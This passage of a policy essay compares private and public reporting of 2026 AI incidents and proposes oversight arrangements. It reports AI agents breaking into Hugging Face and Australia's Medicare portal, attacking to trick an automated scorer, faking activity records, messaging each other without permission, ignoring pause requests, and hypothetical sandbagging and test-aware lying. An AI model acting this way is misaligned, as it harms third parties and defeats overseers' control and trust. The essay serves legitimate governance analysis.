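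### If testers found a misaligned model

Suppose CAISSI's testers discovered that a new model was hiding its actions from its developers. They would tell the company, which might fix the fault or release the model anyway. They could also tell Kratsios and Cairncross, who could take the warning to the president. If the people around him agreed, the Commerce Department might use export controls again, as it did with Mythos and Fable. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem because they were designed to keep technology from foreigners, whereas a misaligned model could do its damage inside the company that built it.

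If the White House decided to do nothing, the testers could not publish a report disagreeing. That might be acceptable if the president's advisers had good reasons, but nobody outside would know there was a decision to explain. British testers who found the same fault would be more likely to see it published, at least in the company's own words, but less likely to stop the model.

All of this assumes that the company had handed the model over. The June order allows developers to consult the government about models they are still building, but the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps to automate their own research. A company that did this would have no release date, so it could run its most dangerous model for months before the order invited it to give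 the government access.

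## What private reports and public disclosures led to in 2026

A model that OpenAI used only internally was behind most of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. OpenAI never planned to release the model, so the government would not have been invited to examine it under Trump's order. Outsiders heard about it only after its agents had broken into another company's computers. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since acknowledged incidents with their own models. Companies, officials and the public learned of these incidents in a different order each time, so comparing them gives some idea of what private and public reports lead to.

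| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew | First consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Soon after OpenAI did; exact date unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI stops tests and delays training; Anthropic reviews its own tests |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, when staff noticed an email that had arrived on 10 September | 24 September | Officials take the portal offline on 15 September and announce an investigation on 24 September |
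| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic tells the victims on 27 July and plans closer monitoring |
| An incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July but didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by their own agents. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement may have helped them make the connection, since they already knew about that month's attack.

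People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The people leading the response didn't realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, so they made some repairs and testing resumed.

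These private warnings reached people who could have stopped the tests, but the tests continued. That is a bad sign for private reporting, although the warnings went to colleagues in a company that wanted its tests finished, not to a government body. Warnings that work are also less likely to become news. If the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June, hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have heard of it.

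On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published their own 91-page report. Three of their researchers had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked independently had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

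Their report also corrected news stories that had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The researchers told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI adds that the scorer it was actually using didn't check how the agents had found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. Knowing the motive matters for preventing another attack, because a developer who thought the agents were after the answers might simply guard the answers better.

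The researchers also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained faked records of what an agent had done, though METR described the faking as small-scale. An official who reviewed such a model in private would rely on the same kind of record, with fewer outsiders to point out a mistake.

The published reports were incomplete. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been misbehaving since May and continued after the 13th. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. Representative Greg Casar complained to Altman that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

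### One announcement leads to others

The best evidence that publicity helped is Anthropic's statement that it began a large review of its cybersecurity tests in response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, found its incidents the next day and informed the three affected organisations on 27 July, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. It told the public on 30 July.

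The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor its victims noticed any of the three at the time, O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic found them up to three months later among 141,006 test runs, within three days of reading about a competitor's.

Human error played a larger part in Anthropic's incidents than in OpenAI's. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the test environment, Anthropic wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But one older model continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newest model stopped.

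A private warning reaches only the people its sender thinks to include. In July, nobody would have thought to include the Australian agency that runs Medicare, because OpenAI discovered the breach there only during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. For Anthropic, a phone call from OpenAI or a government agency's private instruction to every developer to check its records might have worked just as well as OpenAI's publication.

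Google confirmed the May incident with Gemini in September, after a press report, so the public learned of it about four months late.

The pauses in AI development are harder to credit to publicity. OpenAI locked away the internal model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In late August it was still holding back its Astra model. Anthropic temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident database. Both companies knew what their models had done and might have paused even if nobody else had found out. OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July, two days before its announcement. It also attributes its stricter safeguards partly to how capable Astra had turned out to be.

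### Two weeks in Canberra

Australia's case comes closest to showing what a private report and a public one each led to, because officials had the information two weeks before the public did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events day by day from nearly 100 pages of the officials' emails and text messages, which are now public.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, American time. OpenAI notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, but the other 29 are harder to excuse. On 1 September Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a report by Guardian Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's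 chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. After that, the private report worked fairly well. Within five days of receiving it, Services Australia had confirmed the flaw, informed the country's cyber-intelligence agency and taken the portal offline, before press coverage could alert attackers. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

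The news took longer to reach people who could judge what the breach meant. Services Australia handled it as an ordinary computer-security problem, and the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A minister's adviser had suggested bringing in the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The expectation of public questions was therefore already affecting what officials did in private.

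Officials also tried to control when the public would find out. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He had some reason to, since his staff were still checking records and repairing code. But the portal had been offline for three days, and the emails show that ministerial staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

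The same day, a briefing for the minister called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Less than a week later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the situation was "obviously unacceptable", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The government set up a taskforce, whose findings will also inform planned AI legislation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

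The known damage had hardly changed in those six days. Perhaps the public announcement made officials take the incident as seriously as it deserved, or perhaps politicians exaggerated a small breach because Medicare is popular. The briefing also seems to have judged impact mainly by whether patients' data was at risk. "Low" was a reasonable rating by that measure, but it didn't account for a company's agent having bypassed the blocks on a government computer. The private report led to the hole being closed, and the public announcement led people to ask who should have to report such incidents in future.

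### Subpoenas and speeches in Washington

In the United States, the August reports gave Congress evidence for an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, cited METR's findings when he opened it on 9 September. He sent Altman 16 questions, asked for answers by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

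The subcommittee held an open hearing on 30 September. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) points out that the agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks and had apparently received reasonable scores on alignment tests. He also told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents and that METR had been able to investigate only one incident. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He asked for far more transparency, and for companies to spend much less of their computing power on automating AI research.

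Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September probably did more to get politicians' attention than either technical report. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals that week. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal regulator, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Other members were working on mandatory testing for catastrophic risks, and a bipartisan House bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems.

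A policy adviser quoted in the article said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. If so, they were responding more to a person than to new evidence. Coxon's warning reached Congress two weeks after 128 pages of technical findings. A vivid statement from someone with less to report might have had the same effect.

None of this is known to have become federal law. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* found no bill close to passing in mid-September, when the House had four working days left before the election campaign. The senators' proposal on catastrophic risks had no published text. California passed its frontier-AI bills that month, but legislators there normally introduce bills early in the year, before any of these incidents became public.

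Congress's inaction is only weak evidence that publicity fails. Congress has long failed to pass much narrower rules for technology companies, including a children's online safety bill that both parties supported, as AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. House members also received only some of the internal records of the breach that they had asked OpenAI to provide by 24 August, and those came a week late.

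Officials who could use existing laws did more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's did in September (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In October the FTC subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). That month eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A company can decline a voluntary review but not a subpoena. The FTC's inquiry began in the summer and covers more than the break-ins, so publicity about them may not have prompted it.

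Publicity also turned some people against acting. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, and an advocate for Trump's AI agenda called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But opinion did not split strictly along party lines. Cruz had called the danger "scary stuff" on television the same week and hoped to make progress on the bill about catastrophic risks, and a Republican investigated OpenAI. A private warning to the same senators might have avoided the suspicion about Coxon's motives, but it would have given them less reason to respond.

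### What may have happened out of sight

The record favours publicity partly because only public consequences are visible. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had shared its findings with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Officials may have warned other companies or prevented a second attack, or they may have done nothing more than file the report.

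Private discussions can produce strong measures. Private arguments among senior officials led to the Commerce Department's 19-day block on two Anthropic models, which went further than anything Congress has done. But private pressure can also prevent action. Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phone the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. He left in June, so he wasn't describing the response to these incidents. If such a call did stop a rule after the Hugging Face attack, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had proposed one.

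If OpenAI had announced the Medicare breach on 12 August, it could also have helped attackers by revealing that a government server had an unrepaired flaw. That risk would have justified delaying the public announcement until the portal went offline on 15 September, but not delaying notice to the Australian government, because only the government could fix the flaw.

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in within days but waited until 29 July to publish a technical account. OpenAI has tried something similar with other victims. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. It generally withholds their names when it thinks they need protection, but lets them go public themselves (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). This protects a victim whose website hasn't been repaired,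 though it also spares OpenAI some embarrassment. Reporters still identified the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission as victims.

### A fairer test

This is not a controlled comparison, because the incidents differed in severity, two involved the same company, and the first public one changed how everyone handled the rest. Australia's government might have reacted quite differently to the email if nobody had heard of the Hugging Face incident. The table also leaves out incidents that companies reported privately and governments dealt with quietly.

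The agents were not AGI either. They got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause and left enough records for people to work out what they had done. Kokotajlo fears that people may not notice a similar incident in a year or two, when the systems are far more capable. Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it privately or announce it publicly.

Comparing the organisations that OpenAI notified could provide a better test, because all of them received a private report but only some have told the public. A researcher could record when each one read its notice, when it repaired the flaw, whether it informed a government and whether anything changed afterwards. The severity of a breach might affect whether an organisation goes public, so the researcher would have to compare cases of similar severity. The researcher would also need the companies' internal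 alerts, including those that led someone to stop a test in time, and the government's log of private reports, including what officials did about each. Australians can read part of such a log because Senator Fatima Payman asked for it and the minister tabled it in parliament.

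## Ways to keep some facts secret and decisions accountable

Senator Payman could ask for the Medicare emails because she already knew there had been a breach. Most arrangements between full secrecy and full publicity try to put more people in her position by letting a limited group see the sensitive material and telling everyone else enough to know what to ask for. They tend to fail when the people who see the secret can't act on it.

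### Committees that can read secrets

Since the 1970s, two committees of the US Congress, one in each house, have read classified intelligence on the public's behalf. Members can question agency heads in private and influence the agencies' budgets.

Their best-known success is the Senate committee's investigation of how the CIA interrogated prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Committee staff went through more than six million pages of records that no journalist could have read, and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, with some passages blacked out. The committee concluded that the CIA's brutal methods were not an effective way to get information and that the agency had misled the White House and Congress about them. The CIA disputed parts of this, but the following year Congress restricted government interrogators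 to the methods in the Army's manual. However, the committee started late, and only after a newspaper revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

The same committees failed badly over telephone records. From 2006 the NSA used secret court orders to collect records of who had phoned whom across the United States. Committee members could learn about this, and two of them, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected. In 2011 they warned publicly that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but couldn't say what it was. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so publicly. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor,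 leaked details of the programme, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

The Senate's rules let its intelligence committee vote to publish a secret, but two dissenting members can't publish one on their own. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide the matter.

Legislators may also not understand what they are shown. In 2003, after a briefing on another secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A senator who learned that a model had failed a test for deception would need at least as much expert help. Congress had its own technology think tank until 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it.

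### A select committee on AI

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published in November 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a new committee for AI. A joint committee has members from both houses, and a select committee usually deals with one subject that cuts across the permanent committees. This one would cover automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Companies do this research internally and needn't release anything, so Congress might otherwise hear about it very late.

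Several senators had similar ideas. The committee Ben Ray Luján proposed would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. His letter did not specify its members or exactly what it would oversee. In another letter, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked his party's leaders to consider a committee with "power and resources" that would keep constant attention on AI. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance themselves beyond human control. He didn't mention classified information. A committee without access to it could hold hearings without learning the results of the NSA's cyber tests.

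The intelligence committees' record suggests that a resolution to create the new committee should provide for technical staff with security clearances and a way to publish findings that an agency would rather hide. It should also let members of the minority party demand evidence, because a chairman can keep the committee out of an inquiry. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. Himes wanted to ask how the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

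The new committee may never be created. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of their incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader. He hadn't taken a position on a joint committee, which his opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had backed. The Republican Ted Cruz said that moving AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Earlier working groups and committees on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times.

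### Reviewers and resident auditors

Legislators mostly see what others have found, but technical reviewers could examine the model themselves. Stix and colleagues want companies to brief officials and security-cleared staff on a system before using it internally. An outside expert with clearance to see classified material could then check the company's claims. The Drell panel did roughly this for nuclear warheads in 1990.

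*AI Emergency Preparedness* goes further by proposing that the government place auditors permanently inside AI companies, like the inspectors who work at American nuclear power plants. Government officials would also regularly interview the companies' employees. An auditor working inside OpenAI might have heard in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the attack on Hugging Face and stayed six days.

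Auditors who spend years at one company can come to think like its staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its inspectors between plants for that reason. It can also order a plant to shut down, so operators have to take inspectors' complaints seriously. The voluntary White House accord gives nobody that power over AI companies.

Auditors also face a technical difficulty that is likely to grow and that security clearances and on-site access would not solve. Nat Purser, who works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of every frontier developer, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful, partly because it is harder to tell why they do things. "AI Emergency Preparedness" describes a hypothetical model that seems helpful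 and can recognise when people are testing it. The evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying.

Another objection is that reviewers who accept a clearance can no longer speak freely. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for official review. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book. A scientist who has seen classified test results might reasonably avoid writing about AI at all, even from public sources. An agency can also withdraw the clearance of a reviewer it finds inconvenient, and reviewers who depend on that agency for future work have a further reason to soften their criticism.

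The objection is serious, but the reviewers' terms of employment could address much of it. Each reviewer could have the right to publish an unclassified verdict by a fixed date. The agency could remove only specific facts, would have to give its reasons, and would have to announce any dismissal. Experts without clearances could examine everything that isn't classified, so the agency would not control every qualified critic.

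### Dissent from inside

In the "AI Emergency Preparedness" scenario, a few employees expect their company to let a dangerous model do research on its own, but they don't know whom in the government to tell or what it would take for anyone to listen. The paper therefore recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed a dissent channel for a secret government project. It would have to resolve each concern rather than just record it, and a surrogate could argue the case to keep the person who raised it anonymous. Anonymity may be hard to preserve if only a few dozen people work on the project, since colleagues can often guess who raised a concern. A board of experts would also sit above the technical staff, with binding authority from Congress over decisions such as whether to train a new model or expand an existing one's permissions.

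She would also consider making it easier for whistleblowers to qualify for legal protection. One existing law refers to a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when the evidence is an odd test result. Under her alternative, whistleblowers would only need to reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. More people would then come forward, including some who were mistaken. That seems acceptable if they report to a cleared official, but riskier if they report to a newspaper.

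American intelligence employees already have a legal route to Congress through an inspector general. In August 2019 one of them complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not pass it to the intelligence committees within the seven days the law allowed. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Because they knew about it, the committees could press for it, and they received it a little over two weeks later.

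California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers can't punish them for reporting dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer on another team who found evidence of danger might not be protected.

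### Laws that allow redactions

SB 53 also divides information between officials and the public. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model it releases. It must report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents, combined and without names.

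SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Critics of such laws fear that companies will redact so much that the disclosure rules achieve little, and these grounds are broad enough for a company to hide nearly anything embarrassing. As safeguards, the law requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years.

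Readers can therefore see that something is missing, as Thompson's rule about secrecy requires. But the law does not require anyone to compare the redacted and full versions before publication, so an improper redaction may last until an investigator checks. Under a stricter law, an official would receive the full text at the start, and each redaction would expire unless the company renewed it.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident may hide more than the redactions do. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control both count only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it has happened. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to bring it out. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it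 would probably be reportable only as deception, if at all.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security information. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Europeans therefore have officials who can object on their behalf, but the public may not learn what concerned those officials.

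A federal law might replace some of these rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government and would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. These requirements would cover the internal research that releases and injuries don't reveal.

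Congress can also set a deadline for informing the public about classified work. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the Defense Department to publish an unclassified summary of a report on its AI systems within 30 days of sending the full report to congressional committees. A deadline prevents officials from waiting for a convenient moment, but they can still write an accurate summary that reveals almost nothing. Legislators who have read the full report would notice how little the summary reveals, but they would need permission to tell the public.

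### When the agency uses AI itself

All these arrangements assume that officials can find out why their own agency did something. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, questions this in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Citizens can't see how security agencies make decisions, and even developers often can't explain why an AI model produced a particular answer. If an agency relies on such a model, a senator with full clearance might read the whole file and still not learn why the model labelled someone a threat. Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI like covert action, which the president must approve and report to the intelligence committees.

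A closed channel for AGI could have the same problem. Its reviewers would have far more test records than they could read, so they would probably ask an AI model to sort them. They would then rely on one model's judgement of another, and nobody outside the channel would know how much they relied on it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a programme to give government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own services (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). The company also planned to test tools over the following year that show reviewers what information officials gave an AI system, what the system answered and which other tools it used. The oversight bodies would keep control of their evidence and findings, which only authorised officials could see.

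With such records, a reviewer could discover, for example, that an analyst had given the model an outdated file. The records wouldn't necessarily explain the model's answer, however, so its reasoning would remain partly hidden. The public would learn nothing directly, because only officials would see the findings.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the matter because it works with national-security agencies, as its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out. Under its agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, OpenAI keeps full discretion over its own safety measures and has employees with security clearances involved. It would therefore be training the people who check how its customers use its products, and the credits might make those people customers too. OpenAI says that it should not itself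 oversee the government and that the tools will work with other developers' models where feasible. An oversight body with enough of its own money could accept the training and buy its tools elsewhere.

### Publishing nearly everything except the weights

The public would learn far more under Kokotajlo's proposals in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies or governments to adopt rules that would make it hard to break the promise unnoticed. Once its systems reached a set score on chosen tests, a company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have heavily monitored access to all the models the company was still using internally, so that they could look for misalignment. The company would publish a safety case, keep it up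 to date and invite comments, and its employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

None of this requires releasing the weights. Researchers would send a model questions and tasks through a connection that the company controlled, and the company could cut off anyone who seemed to be planning an attack. Some methods of finding hidden goals wouldn't work through this connection because they involve looking at the numbers inside a model. A smaller group could do that research on the company's premises.

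Under this plan, the duty to publish begins only when a model's test score reaches a threshold. A model that hid its abilities would score too low to trigger it, and a company could also avoid running the tests. It would be safer to let the auditor choose the tests, and to start the duty on a fixed date or when a company uses a certain amount of computing power.

Rivals would learn something even without the weights. If one in a thousand of ten thousand outside researchers were a spy, there would be ten spies, and a competitor could use a model's answers to train its own. Published scores would also show how far behind everyone else was. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback. A company could reduce it by publishing scores in broad ranges, or a few months late, while reporting signs of misalignment promptly. A rival that hears that a model cheated on a safety test may look for the same fault in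 its own models, which would benefit everyone. But it might also speed up because it expects the leader to be delayed.

### One warning under three systems

Suppose a company has trained a model that it uses for its own research and doesn't plan to release. The model scores 40% on a test of research skill. Under the company's rules, a score above 60% would require much stricter monitoring.

A tester suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming. She trains a copy of it on 50 solved problems, and the copy then scores 85% on new ones. Fifty examples seem too few to teach so much, so the model may have been hiding its ability. But the automatic scorer may instead have rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format, and the examples taught the copy the right one.

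As signed in 2025, SB 53 would probably not treat this result as a critical safety incident, because it came from a test designed to expose hidden ability. The result might appear in the next quarterly summary to the state, which the public can't request. The company wouldn't have to publish a report on the model either, because it doesn't plan to release it.

The table shows what could happen under a closed system, a mixed one and an open one. Day 0 is the day of the test, and all the dates are invented.

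| What could be secret | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | A classified office on day 3; the public only through a leak | An auditor on day 0; everyone on day 15 | Everyone on day 1 |
| What the model can do and what went wrong | The same office on day 3 | Government testers and a legislative committee on day 3; the public gets score ranges on day 15 | Everyone on day 1, with exact scores |
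| Technical details and weights | The office's testers get the test on day 5; the company keeps the weights | Cleared reviewers get the test on day 5 and the public after six months; the company keeps the weights | Everyone gets the test on day 1; thousands of researchers can use the model from day 7; the company keeps the weights |
| The deliberations | Only the people in the room | The committee gets the minutes on day 30; the public gets the vote and unsigned dissents that day and a full record after five years | Anyone can watch the meetings |
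| The rules and decisions | The company hears the decision on day 20 | Everyone knows the rules beforehand and gets the decision and reasons on day 30 | Everyone knows the rules beforehand and gets the decision and reasons on day 20 |

In the closed system, the company's engineers tell the office that formatting probably explains the result. The few people there who can judge this are busy with other work, so they let the company keep using the model. The tester disagrees and tells her manager. If the engineers are right, the matter ends quickly and without panic. If they are wrong, a model that deceives its developers continues to do research for them, and no outsider knows enough to ask about it.

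In the open system, newspapers report on day 2 that a company has caught its AI lying. On day 4 a student marks the original answers by hand and finds that the correct score was 55%, so formatting explains 15 of the 45 points and the other 30 remain unexplained. The company might have taken weeks to find this. But the test is now on the internet, where the next model may learn the answers from its training data or read how the tester caught the last one. Rivals also know how capable the model may be. The officials are on camera, so they avoid saying anything they might regret.

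In the mixed system, the auditor hears about the test the same day, and cleared reviewers find the formatting error in the second week. The company asks to keep even the score ranges out of the notice on day 15 because they would help competitors. The auditor refuses because the public would then learn only that something had gone wrong. On day 30 the officials vote five to two to let the model continue under stricter monitoring, and publish their reasons. The two dissenters wanted to stop it. Anyone can compare the arguments, and the committee can check that the published version matches the minutes.

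The mixed system could still fail if the company didn't tell the auditor or the agency classified the score. A model that really is deceptive could also do a lot of damage in 30 days if it has access to the company's computers. The rules should therefore restrict the model from day 0 as if it had scored 85%, until the officials decide. The company would then lose research time with each day of delay, which would give it a reason to help the reviewers finish.
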